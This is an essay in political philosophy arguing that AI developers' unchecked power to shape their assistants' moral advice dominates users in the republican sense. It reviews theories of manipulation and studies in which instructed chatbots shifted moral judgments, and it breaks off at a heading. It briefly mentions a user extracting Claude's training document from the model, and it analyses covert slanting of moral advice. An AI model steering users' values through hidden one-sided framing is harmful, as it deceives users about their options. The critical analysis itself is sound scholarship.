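# Freedom from Domination as a Reason to Limit AI Developers' Influence on Users' Values

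## What is freedom as non-domination, and why apply it to AI developers?

Freedom as non-domination is a conception of political liberty on which people are free only if no one else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used. The idea belongs to republicanism, a school of political theory with no link to any party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, the historian Quentin Skinner traced it through a line of writers that includes Machiavelli, the English republicans and many of the American founders, and the philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop it into a present-day doctrine. Some writers call the modern school neo-republicanism to distinguish it from the old one. Republicans have used the idea to criticise slavery, marriage law and employers' power to fire at will, and in the 2020s some of them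 began applying it to artificial intelligence.

The companies that train AI models (developers) decide how those models talk about right and wrong, and can change this at will. This gives them value influence, the capacity to change, through their models, what users believe is good, right or important. Two common objections are that a developer might force its values on people, or that it might favour one reasonable moral outlook over the rest. The objection in republican political theory is instead that users depend on the developer's goodwill. It is debatable whether this explains the worry any better. The remedy is also debatable, and could be a neutral AI or a developer that outsiders can inspect, challenge and control.

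In an invented case, Maria's father can no longer manage alone, and every few weeks she asks an AI assistant whether she should move him into a care home. The assistant gives balanced advice about what she may owe her father and herself, and leaves the decision to her. But the company behind the assistant could make it favour family duty or personal freedom overnight, without telling her. Even if the company has no plan to do this, a republican thinks something may already be wrong while the advice is still good.

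### The kindly master

On the most familiar view of liberty, Maria has nothing to complain about. Isaiah Berlin's lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" gave that view its standard form, which is that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with their choices. Berlin called this negative liberty and contrasted it with positive liberty, or self-mastery, which a gambler shows when he wants to stop gambling and does. He distrusted positive liberty because it gives rulers an excuse to coerce people for the sake of what they "really" want. Republicans, like Berlin, define freedom as an absence rather than as self-mastery, but for them it is the absence of domination, not of interference.

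In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) reaches the idea of freedom as non-domination in two steps. Thomas Hobbes thought that people lose their freedom only when something blocks the option they want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, so every option must be open, including those the person doesn't want. Pettit agrees and adds a second requirement, that nobody else can close those options at will. A doorkeeper who can shut any open door has what Pettit calls standby control. Whoever walks through does so because the doorkeeper allows it, and Pettit thinks this makes the choice unfree whether or not a door ever closes.

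The classic example, which goes back to Rome, is a kindly master who leaves his slaves alone although he has every legal right to whip them. If freedom is non-interference, these slaves have a good deal of it. They are freer than the slaves of a brutal master, and a slave becomes freer still as he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Most people balk at this conclusion. The slave's life may be going better, but it seems odd to call the improvement freedom when the master could end it on a whim. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

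The same reasoning applies to whole peoples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imagines a colony whose imperial rulers take little interest in governing it. The colonists revolt, win, and set up a government that passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is non-interference, they are now less free. Joseph Priestley, writing in the 1760s, thought the American colonies were in servitude even though they were lightly governed, because a power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

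Pettit gives more familiar examples of kindly masters, such as a husband whose culture or law gives him powers that his wife lacks, or an employer, possibly a corporate one, who may dismiss workers at will. Critics answer that people under such masters face only a risk of interference, and that unused power by itself takes nothing from them. If interference is the whole problem, a better master solves it, but republicans want the master to have less power over others. A developer that hires thoughtful ethicists to write its guidelines has done something about interference but nothing about its power over users.

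### The definition, term by term

In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett give the most compact definition of freedom as non-domination. On their account, A is free to do X or not to do X insofar as no other party, B, has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily with that choice. If some B has that ability, B dominates A. Non-domination is the secure absence of domination.

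*A and B* are individuals or suitably organised groups. A corporation qualifies because its hierarchy gives it lasting purposes and gets employees to act on them, but a mass of shoppers whose purchases happen to move a price does not. So the definition covers a developer but not "the market" or "the internet". It also applies whether or not an AI model has a will of its own, since the B in Maria's case is the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry discusses theorists who reject the restriction to agents, such as Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan, and think social norms and structures can dominate too. The standard republican reply is that structures make it possible for agents to dominate.

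Lovett and Pettit's examples of interference are physically stopping someone from taking an option, penalising them for taking it, threatening a penalty, and deceiving them about whether the option is available or what it is worth. If Maria's company interferes with her choice at all, it does so by misrepresenting her options, and it is hard to say whether a shift of moral emphasis amounts to that.

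The word *voluntarily* in the definition excludes accidents. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, gives the example of a passenger who takes a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro without knowing that she wants it. Similarly, a model might come out of training with a moral slant that nobody at the company intended. That would be a defect, possibly a serious one, but the developer would not have interfered with anyone. The developer's standing ability to add a slant on purpose can still count as domination, because the definition refers to the *ability* to interfere and so also covers a kindly master who chooses not to.

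The remaining term is *uncontrolled*, for which older republican texts use "arbitrary". Neither word means random, since a slave who can predict what his master will do is still not free. Neither means unjust, since someone can hold uncontrolled power and use it only for good. Republicans deliberately keep justice out of the definition because otherwise "freedom" would become a name for everything worth having. Maria therefore doesn't need to show that the company's moral views are bad. If she lacks anything, it is protection that would hold up if the company came to want something different. Lovett and Pettit insist that B's being unlikely to want to interfere is no protection.

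Republicans disagree about what counts as controlling a power. On Lovett's procedural view, a power is controlled when rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned reliably constrain it, even as circumstances change. Pettit's democratic view requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she asks for them that evening and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Maria could make a similar arrangement by telling the assistant to remind her of her own needs whenever guilt gets the better of her, but only if the company could not quietly rewrite that instruction.

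The two readings can lead to different conclusions in practice. Suppose a published and well-enforced rule barred the company from altering the assistant's moral defaults without notice. On Lovett's reading, this would remove much of the domination. On Pettit's, it would also matter who controls the rule. If neither Maria nor anyone answerable to her had a say in it, she would still be subject to someone else's will. Neither reading requires a developer to give up all discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, the central bank, which uses plenty of judgment without dominating anyone so long as it answers to a public understanding of what its powers are for.

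### Degrees, and two kinds of dominator

Domination comes in degrees, so saying that the company dominates Maria doesn't imply that she is a slave. Pettit lists several ways in which it varies. Whoever holds the power may like or dislike interfering, and may or may not use the power. The power may rest on a passing opportunity, like a mugger's, or on a lasting advantage. It may work by removing options, penalizing them or misrepresenting them, and it may be more or less risky to use. By these measures, the company's power over Maria is mild in its means, since misrepresentation is milder than physical force, but it is lasting, and it carries little risk if users can't tell that anything has changed.

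No arrangement can rule out all interference, so republicans need a standard for how much protection is enough. Lovett and Pettit propose an "eyeball test": people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye and the other's power to interfere gives them no reason for fear or deference. The test applies to the basic liberties, which for Pettit include freedom of thought, and everyone should have the same protection. The test is rough and was made for people who meet. Maria will never meet the people who write her assistant's guidelines, and she may well defer to the assistant without ever considering that people shape how it responds.

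Domination can be private, which Roman republicans called *dominium*, or governmental, which they called *imperium*. A master, a husband or a company can dominate privately. The usual remedy is law, but law requires a state, which has a formidable power of its own to interfere. Republicans accept this and ask that the people control the state. A developer's hold on its users is private power, but a government that could tell developers what their models should say about family duty would have *imperium* over the same users.

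### How a developer sets a model's moral conduct

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developer then trains it further to favour some kinds of answer over others, using written guidelines. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published a long statement of the values it wants the model to have, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a target that staff train toward and test against. Users cannot see everything that goes into this training.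 Askell and colleagues expect to use some narrower guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them widely. The constitution itself was not public at first. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reveal the text in late 2025, after which Askell confirmed that it was part of training, and the company released it in January. Developers can also influence a model without training it, by writing a system prompt, which is a block of instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. The developer, or a business that builds an app on the model, can write one that the user never sees and can change it in a few minutes.

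Both companies have noticed the danger. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them toward its own views could have an "outsized effect" on society, and they want it to offer balanced perspectives and respect users' right to reach their own conclusions. OpenAI does not want to end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", and promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. These commitments are worth having, and publishing them lets outsiders catch a breach, but they record what the companies want at present. Askell and colleagues say their document is likely to change in important ways. Anyone on the staff at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and the public can send feedback, but the company gives final approval. Unless something outside the company holds it to its word, Maria still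 depends on its goodwill, as she would under a kindly master.

Hamilton makes the broader republican case against technology companies, using advertising and social media algorithms as examples. A man shopping online for an engagement ring opens a private browsing window so that targeted advertisements won't give the surprise away. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has already changed what he does. Hamilton adds that such companies can also shape what users think, and that users have hardly any means of holding them to account. Feeds and advertisements are quite different from an assistant that answers moral questions, so the argument applies to such assistants by analogy. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, a 2025 commentary on personalised AI advisors, is closer to Maria's situation. It proposes that designers of such advisors prioritise non-domination, and that the public be able to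 contest the norms the advisors follow.

Hamilton discusses a republican argument on the other side. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram think that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because software has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion, and is never hungry or proud. They make an exception for algorithms that simply pass on their creators' will, such as a bank's lending software that customers have no power to challenge. A model trained on its developer's own statement of values looks a lot like such an algorithm.

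### Public reason

The usual case for neutral AI comes instead from the political liberalism of the American philosopher John Rawls. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls says a basic feature of democracy is that reasonable people hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. These people also exercise coercive power over one another through the law. As *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains, they therefore have what Rawls called a duty of civility to justify their positions on political questions by a shared conception of justice, not by their own creeds. Such reasoning is called public reason. Jonathan Quong's *Public Reason* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general requirement that the rules of common life be in some sense justifiable or acceptable to everyone over whom they claim authority. It is natural to infer that an assistant which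 talks with Catholics, Confucians and atheists should not push any of them toward a particular view of the good life. That inference needs an argument, because Rawls was writing about citizens who make law for each other, and an assistant that gives advice about a care home is not making law.

By that standard Maria's assistant does well. It gives duty and freedom a fair hearing and takes no side. A republican can grant this and still object, because the objection is about who could change the assistant's answer and what would stop them. Conversely, suppose Maria had knowingly chosen an assistant that openly favored family duty, and the company could not change it without her knowledge. That assistant would fail as a neutral adviser, but it might still leave her freer, in the republican sense, than the balanced one she has now.

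## Does shaping someone's moral views count as interfering with them?

Maria can choose whether to move her father into a care home, but her belief that a daughter owes her father a great deal isn't a choice, at least in the sense that the republican definition needs. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) describes the options in a choice as possibilities that people can realize or not, depending on their wishes, and Maria can't stop believing in family duty because she would like to. So a company might change what she thinks about duty without interfering with any of her choices. If so, the power to change her belief isn't a power to interfere, and the republican complaint about developers fails regardless of who controls them.

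The argument has to connect Maria's moral views to something she chooses, even though many republicans speak of free persons more than of free choices. Their emphasis might suggest that Maria could be less free as a person even if all her choices are intact. But Pettit, who gives persons priority, still explains a free person as someone who is secure in a range of important choices. Lovett's *The Freedom of Choice and Persons in Republican Theory* (2025) goes further and defends the language of choice as better for most purposes other than rhetoric.

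### Removing, replacing and misrepresenting

Pettit thinks that one party can interfere with another's choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to do so. Suppose Maria's brother wants their father to stay at home. He could remove the care home from her options by withholding a signature that the law requires. He could also threaten never to speak to her again if she chooses the care home. She could still choose it, but Pettit would say that her brother has replaced it with a worse option, the care home plus a family rift, because the rift matters to her. If he offered to pay for a live-in carer instead, he would not be interfering, because he would be adding an option that she could turn down and leaving her others in place.

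The brother could also misrepresent the care home. He might tell her that the staff neglect people when he knows they don't. Or he might manipulate her view of the home without lying, for instance by calling it "the institution" and bringing up their late mother whenever she mentions it. Pettit classes both as misrepresentation because each leaves her with a worse understanding of her options.

An AI assistant can't withhold signatures or easily punish Maria, so the remaining way it could interfere with her choice is by misrepresenting her options. Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think only prevention reduces freedom in a particular choice. They can allow that a deceived person loses some freedom overall, because she can no longer take the option without being deceived about it. Pettit finds it more natural to say that misrepresenting someone's options makes her less free in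 that very choice. Readers who agree with Steiner need not pursue the question further, because an assistant that only talks will rarely prevent anyone from doing anything.

Maria's choice does depend on her moral views. In a chapter on deliberation, Pettit points out that people reason from premises about what makes an option desirable, such as that it would be fun or that it would be fair to other people. Lovett and Pettit count deceiving people about the value of their options as interference, and for Maria much of the value of keeping her father at home is moral. So someone who deliberately gives her a false idea of what is fair to her father has interfered with her choice, even without mentioning the care home.

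### Why honest argument is normally exempt

Interference can't include every influence on a choice, or nobody could give advice without putting someone's freedom at risk. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's classic definition of power, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. That definition covers a friend who persuades B with a good argument, so the republican notion of interference has to be narrower. An honest argument leaves Maria's options unchanged and, if it is good, helps her see them more clearly. She can also reject it, as she could reject her brother's money.

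Galley, in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, gives a more positive reason for the exemption. Galley defines persuasion as offering reasons with the intention of changing someone's mind on a moral matter, and thinks that doing so recognizes people as rational agents. Galley even sees some obligation to keep trying to persuade people whose ability to handle moral reasons we distrust, since giving up on them for that reason would be paternalistic. The argument is about what people owe one another, but if it applies to assistants at all, an assistant that told Maria plainly "you are asking too much of yourself, and here is why" would be more defensible than one that steered her toward the same conclusion without saying so.

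It is much harder to say where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Noggle sorts the existing accounts into five families and finds problems with all of them. Robert Goodin thought that manipulation was deceptive and went against what the target would otherwise have decided. Alan Ware thought it was essential that the target either didn't know about the influence or didn't understand it. Ware's account is relevant to Maria's case because it explicitly includes changing someone's "tastes, lifestyle, values", though it also requires the manipulator to structure the target's alternatives so that a particular choice becomes more likely. Noggle objects to both accounts that nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even when they are done openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes making someone feel guilty about what she prefers in its list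 of tactics. Maria might know exactly what her brother is doing when he mentions their mother, and give in anyway.

Noggle's earlier paper, *Manipulative Actions*, gives a simpler account. It describes manipulation as leading people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals they are trying to live up to. Honest argument is usually fine on this account because it helps people toward those ideals. It is also fairly clear what would count as leading someone astray about visiting hours. Moral influence is harder to judge, because people who disagree about family duty will also disagree about what counts as leading someone astray about it.

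### Capasso on manipulation and control

In *Manipulation as digital invasion*, Marianna Capasso gives a republican account of manipulation, with digital nudges as the main case. These are features of a screen or website that steer people without forbidding anything. Capasso treats manipulation as a kind of misrepresentation that doesn't require lying. It distorts how people understand their options and leaves them unsure how and why someone is influencing them, so that they are, in Pettit's phrase, "forming [their] will in the dark".

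Capasso counts manipulation as interference that needs a justification, but not yet as domination. It becomes what Pettit calls an invasion only when the person being manipulated doesn't control it. Suppose Maria tells her assistant to use any rhetorical trick to get her to take one weekend off a month. If it then plays on her feelings, it manipulates her, but on her orders, and she can stop it. Publicity alone does not make manipulation acceptable, because a company's users could all know that it manipulates them and still be unable to stop it. Capasso adds that a benevolent manipulator still has the power to manipulate, just as a kindly master still has the power to interfere.

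Capasso then proposes four tests and says that a nudge is an invasion if it meets at least one of them. To apply them to Maria, suppose that the company does change the assistant overnight. Every sentence the assistant writes is still true, but it now begins with what parents give up for their children, describes care homes mostly through residents who miss their families, and mentions Maria's exhaustion only in the last line.

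One test is whether the nudge is hostile, meaning that it fails to track the person's interests. Capasso's examples are bias, discrimination and fraud. The overnight change may serve Maria's interests if she would put her father first after a month's reflection, but it probably doesn't if a home-care firm paid the company to make it. A republican shouldn't be very reassured by a favorable result, because a kind master can also track his slaves' interests.

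Another test is whether the nudge distorts an option the person values, in a matter of some importance. How to look after a parent is surely important enough, and after a few weeks of the new answers the care home may look to Maria like abandonment. She could check some of that distortion by finding out how often residents get visitors and how many of them settle in. But there is no agreed, undistorted standard for how much a father's loneliness should count against a daughter's exhaustion. So the test works well for facts but badly for moral emphasis, which is what the company has changed.

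Exposure to uncontrolled misrepresentation is the test that best fits Maria's case. Capasso includes omissions and floods of information as well as falsehoods, and mentions an experiment in which Facebook altered many users' news feeds without telling them. Maria's company likewise told nobody and followed no rule that users could hold it to. If the new answers misrepresent anything, she has no control over that.

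The remaining test, which Capasso calls displacement, is whether the nudge leaves people unable to check it and push back. Maria can push back a little by asking for the opposing case, calling a friend, or putting the same question to another company's assistant. But she has to suspect something first, and the old answers that might have made her suspicious are gone, so she has less control than these options suggest.

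On balance, the overnight change looks like an invasion, as long as it misrepresents something. But Capasso requires an influence to meet only one of the tests, which is too loose. A hostile nudge would count as an invasion even if the person had full control over it, which contradicts the claim that control makes the difference. Elsewhere Capasso describes invasion as completely displacing the will, so that the manipulator becomes the sole author of the decision. A slanted answer about care homes does not do that. The account would be more consistent if lack of control were a necessary condition and the other tests measured how serious an invasion was.

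### Manipulating people with the truth

Capasso also claims that people can manipulate others using only correct arguments and true statements. If so, the assistant's new answers could be manipulative even though they contain nothing else, which casts some doubt on the exemption for honest argument.

The claim seems right. A manipulator can choose which truths to tell, pile up those that favor one conclusion, and narrow the options under discussion without saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation raises the same worry about nudges that only inform. Nutrition labels are accurate, but because they give facts about health and none about taste, they may lead people to choose food for health reasons. Similarly, a long and accurate answer about parental sacrifice can lead Maria to focus on sacrifice.

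So the exemption must rest on something other than truth, and openness is a better candidate. When a friend argues with Maria, she can see that he is trying to change her mind, guess why, and answer back. If the assistant told her at the start that its maker had set it to favor family duty, its answers would be much more like the friend's arguments, and she could discount them as she saw fit. Because the company made the change silently, she mistakes one-sided advice for a balanced opinion. The company has misrepresented the advice as a whole, and through it her options.

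Capasso's definition is too broad, though. If manipulation is influence that leaves people unsure how and why it works on them, then almost everything a language model tells Maria could qualify, because she doesn't know how it arrives at any of its answers. Every speaker also leaves things out, and a doctor with ten minutes leaves out nearly everything. A nutrition label that puts calories first is hardly manipulative either. Selection seems to be misrepresentation only when someone intends it to leave people with a picture they would reject if they knew how he had put it together. This test is still vague and doesn't cover open guilt-tripping, but it excludes ordinary advice.

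Pettit seems fairly permissive about which kinds of influence count as interference. Some countries presume that people consent to donate their organs unless they opt out, and critics have asked whether this default manipulates people. According to Capasso, Pettit thinks it does not, because people learn something from it about the merits of donating and it distorts none of the options they value. Capasso is less sure that defaults in general are free of manipulation. By Pettit's standard, an assistant that favored family duty by default might only be persuading users, as long as the default was public and easy to switch off, but Maria's company has met neither condition.

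### Harris on controlling someone's evidence

In *Epistemic Domination*, the philosopher Keith Harris begins with evidence instead of options, so the gap between choices and beliefs doesn't arise in the same way. Harris defines epistemic domination as "the nonmutual capacity of one party to control the evidence available to another". People can use this capacity by telling others things, deciding whom they hear from, or selecting the documents and pictures they see. Harris notes that carefully edited footage can mislead even when no frame is fabricated. A party can have the capacity without ever using it, like Pettit's kindly master, whom Harris has in mind.

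Harris counts control over what someone knows as domination only if it is "nonmutual", meaning that the imbalance is overwhelming, even if control doesn't run entirely one way. Partners who depend on each other for information each control much of what the other knows, but neither dominates. Each has a reason to cooperate, since the other could retaliate, and each would find it hard to fool someone who supplies half of their own information. Maria, by contrast, provides almost all the information her assistant has about her father, but she has almost no influence on what the company that makes it knows or believes.

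Epistemic domination also comes in degrees. Parents have a lot of it over small children, while a teacher has less, for a shorter time and on fewer subjects. One party's share usually shrinks as another's grows. Harris says in *On Epistemic Domination*, a 2025 post on the Blog of the APA, that prominent media figures have some of this power over their audiences but that the wide choice of media weakens it a lot. By this measure, the company behind Maria's assistant has a modest amount while she still talks to her brother, her doctor and the neighbors. It has more if she starts taking every hard question to the assistant.

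Harris thinks epistemic domination can be beneficial, as when parents steer children toward reliable sources. Some of it is also unavoidable, because people will always differ in how much of one another's evidence they control, and specialists will control much of what everyone else can learn about their fields. Harris reserves "malignant" for domination that someone intends as an obstacle to knowledge, justified belief and the like. But benign domination can also do harm, because someone who realizes that her evidence depends on another party's will may stop trusting it, even if that party is honest and well informed. For example, Maria might read an article about how companies set their models' values and then reject good advice from a model.

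Epistemic domination is not a kind of domination in the republican sense, because Harris's definition doesn't require the power to be unchecked. A teacher who follows a set curriculum under regular inspection still epistemically dominates the class, but a republican would have little or no complaint. To turn Harris's idea into a complaint against developers, one has to add that nobody checks their power. The complaint then rests mostly on the republican part of the theory, but Harris contributes something Pettit's list lacks, a way to describe power over what people believe before they choose anything.

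### Three ways to close the gap

The safest way to argue that shaping Maria's moral views interferes with her choices is to show that it misrepresents her options. This argument requires no change to Pettit's theory, and it covers lies, hidden slants and telling omissions. It also works in moral matters, because the person's own standards can serve as the baseline. If Maria thinks that her health counts for something, an answer that plays down what years of caring do to carers misrepresents her options by her own standards. But suppose that the assistant gradually changes those standards, so that after two years she no longer thinks her health should count for much. The argument still covers the slanted answers she received along the way, but it doesn't cover later answers that skip over her health, because they no longer misrepresent anything by her standards.

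Pettit's way of telling options apart suggests a cleverer argument that shaping values is interference. Two versions of an option are different options only if the difference matters to the person or counts conventionally as mattering. So if the company gets Maria to care more about duty, it replaces the option "the care home" with "the care home, in breach of duty", even though it changes nothing about the care home itself. But this argument proves too much. Maria's friend would also replace her options whenever he gave her a good reason to care about something new, so honest argument would count as interference too.

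Control of evidence goes further than misrepresentation because it applies to beliefs directly. It suits the factual side of a moral question well, including what care homes are like, what other families do and what tends to happen to carers, but it suits the moral side less well. A moral outlook depends partly on what people notice and care about, so two people with identical evidence can disagree about what a daughter owes. The harms Harris describes are also epistemic, such as false belief, lost justification and confusion about whom to trust. If the company changed Maria's sense of what matters most but left her with true, well-supported beliefs, it might have done her no harm of this kind.

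The last and boldest proposal is that value influence shapes the will before any choice arises. One version appears in a political theory paper that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with light guidance from Yascha Mounk, who printed it in his Persuasion article *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated*. The paper also uses the term "epistemic domination", but for an arbitrary capacity to shape the conditions in which a political community forms its judgments, and it excludes editors and teachers who work under adequate constraints. It places this power "upstream" of the power that concerns Pettit, which is the power to interfere in choices. This is a little unfair to Pettit. The paper concludes that a citizen whom nobody restricts, penalizes or coerces suffers no interference in his sense, but somebody could still be misrepresenting her options, which he also counts as interference.

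Still, the paper is right that some influence comes too early for Pettit's theory to count it as interference. Pettit accepts Berlin's point that a prisoner can't gain freedom by learning to like prison. By the same reasoning, Maria doesn't lose any freedom when someone changes what she wants. Suppose the company has made her believe so firmly in family duty that she would now never consider the care home. The care home is still open to her and she understands what it offers, so on Pettit's theory she is exactly as free to choose it as before.

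Anyone who says that Maria has nevertheless lost freedom needs an account of what makes values a person's own. Everyone gets their values from somewhere. Maria's belief in duty may have come from her grandmother, so the account has to explain why the grandmother's influence was acceptable and the company's is not. That requires a theory of autonomy, which Pettit deliberately avoids. He writes about social freedom, which other agents can reduce, rather than ethical freedom, which people can lack through weakness of will. A republican who adds a theory of autonomy comes close to the positive liberty that Berlin distrusted, and may end up telling Maria that what she sincerely wants isn't what she "really" wants.

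One could try to avoid this by asking only who has uncontrolled power over how Maria's values form, without judging the values. I think the obvious model would be Harris's definition plus a republican check, or something like it. But one would still need a list of the ways to interfere with forming a value, like Pettit's list for choices, and nobody can draw up that list without some idea of what forming a value properly involves. A thin theory of autonomy may be enough. Pettit's own theory covers one extreme, since it holds that people must have the capacity to choose before we can ask whether they are free. Maria would have lost something Pettit thinks a society should protect if years of reliance on the assistant left her unable to think such a decision through, but not if they merely changed her outlook.

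A strict republican should concede that changing someone's moral outlook is not in itself interference, even when a company does it deliberately and profits from it. A company that argues openly doesn't interfere with anyone. Quiet influence over many years may well wrong people even if the company never misrepresents an option, but republican theory as it stands doesn't explain how.

The republican complaint survives this concession, because domination depends on what a developer is *able* to do. A company that can use training and system prompts to make its assistant argue honestly with Maria could use them to make it mislead her about her options, assuming that assistants can change people's views at all, which is an empirical question. The company would have this ability even if most of its moral influence were harmless. Pettit adds that dominators must know they have the power, although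 the people under it need not, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both written about theirs. Maria's choice of care for her father also matters enough to count, since Pettit includes managing one's own affairs among the basic liberties. The complaint is therefore about that choice, which someone could tamper with by influencing her moral views. Anyone more troubled by what she will value in ten years also needs a theory of autonomy.

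## Can developers in fact change what users think is right?

The republican complaint assumes that an assistant can change Maria's mind about what she owes her father. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether assistants can do this on moral questions. Their experiments show fairly convincingly that a chatbot can shift people's moral judgments in a single session when instructed to. But the best test so far of slow, hidden influence, which concerned politics, found very little effect.

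### Duties against consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two assistants on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they do good. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the assistants, and after each discussion they decided whether the act in question was appropriate.

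Counting how often people approve of harmful acts would not reveal much. Someone who would kill one person to save five may care a great deal about saving lives or very little about killing. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced in 2013 to score the two inclinations separately. In ten of the dilemmas, the harmful act leads to a better outcome overall, so duty and consequences conflict. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to be justified on either view. Let C be the share of acts a person rejects when both views condemn them, and I the share she rejects when the views conflict. Then

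U = C − I and D = I / (1 − U),

where U is her utilitarian inclination and D her deontological one. Someone who rejects nine acts in ten when they do little good, but only five in ten when they do a lot, has U = 0.4 and D = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. U measures how much the outcome changes her verdict. D measures how often she rejects harm when the outcome hasn't already settled the matter. D has no value when U is 1, so the researchers dropped the five people whose answers were entirely utilitarian.

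In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas three times: alone, then with an assistant a week later, then alone again two weeks after that. Lyu and colleagues rescaled the scores to have an average of about 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 1. Among people who talked to the duty-based assistant, the deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and was still 0.37 two weeks later. Among those who talked to the consequence-based assistant, the utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and was still 0.44 two weeks later. These are big shifts for about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Neither group's other score changed significantly, so the shifts can't be explained by people becoming more agreeable.

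Lyu and colleagues conclude that people internalized the arguments. That may be right, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and after only two weeks some may just have remembered their earlier decisions. New dilemmas at the last stage would have been a better test of whether their general outlook had changed.

The second experiment partly addresses this. Lyu and colleagues recruited 300 Americans, analyzed data from 274, and included a control group that worked through the dilemmas alone. The assistants again shifted people in the expected directions. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. Although the assistants had not argued about any of these policies, the rise in deontological inclination predicted lower agreement with ten of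 them and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The largest effect was about half a point, on abortion rights.

Lyu and colleagues argue that the same moral shift reduced support for both gun bans and torture because thinking in terms of duties makes people wary of actively endorsing anything that might violate a value, so they stay with the status quo. The rise in utilitarian inclination had no significant effect on views of any policy, perhaps because people who agree that outcomes matter still disagree about what the outcomes will be.

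The half point, though, is an indirect effect, an estimate of how much policy views changed through the deontological score. It doesn't establish that people who used the duty-based assistant ended up more opposed to the policies overall than people who used no assistant. The duty-based assistant also lowered utilitarian scores in this experiment, which could have pushed users' policy views the other way.

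### Everyday wrongs and defense budgets

Maria's problem is more ordinary than these dilemmas. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used scenes closer to family life, such as a father who requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. For each of eight scenes, 53 participants recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral it was on a nine-point scale, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. For four scenes, the chatbot tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

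On average, the ratings that started out harsh fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. Those that started out lenient rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though that last average comes from only 26 people. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the changes after the first day were not statistically significant. The effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved was small and inconsistent.

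The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one next time anyway, so some of the shift might have happened without persuasion. The neutral chats are a poor check on this because drops in high ratings and rises in low ones can cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses rule this explanation out. They have weaker evidence for their claim that participants didn't notice the persuasion. They infer it from participants finding the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likable and convincing, but a person can like a chatbot and still know that it is arguing with her. Whether she knows matters a good deal to whether the influence is manipulative.

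Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got much more mixed results in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They recruited 514 Americans, of whom 336 completed the study, and asked them how much the United States should spend on defense. One chatbot argued for cuts and another for increases, both by appealing to fiscal prudence, while a third stayed neutral. On an eight-point scale, people who talked to the chatbot that favored cuts lowered their preferred spending by an average of 0.44 points, but those who talked to the neutral one lowered theirs by 0.25, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People who talked to the chatbot that favored increases raised their preferred spending by an average of 0.18 points, and only their change was significantly different, statistically, from that of the neutral group.

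Wise and colleagues also report that persuasion backfired when it clashed with people's values. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favored cuts, 12 ended up wanting to spend more. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot, so the evidence of backfire is a difference of three people. Liberals showed no backfire by this measure. Of those who heard the case for more spending, 11% wanted to spend less afterward, compared with 13% of those who talked to the neutral chatbot. The study is better evidence that many people don't change their minds, since more than half of the liberals who heard the case for more spending kept their original view.

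### Open argument works better than stealth

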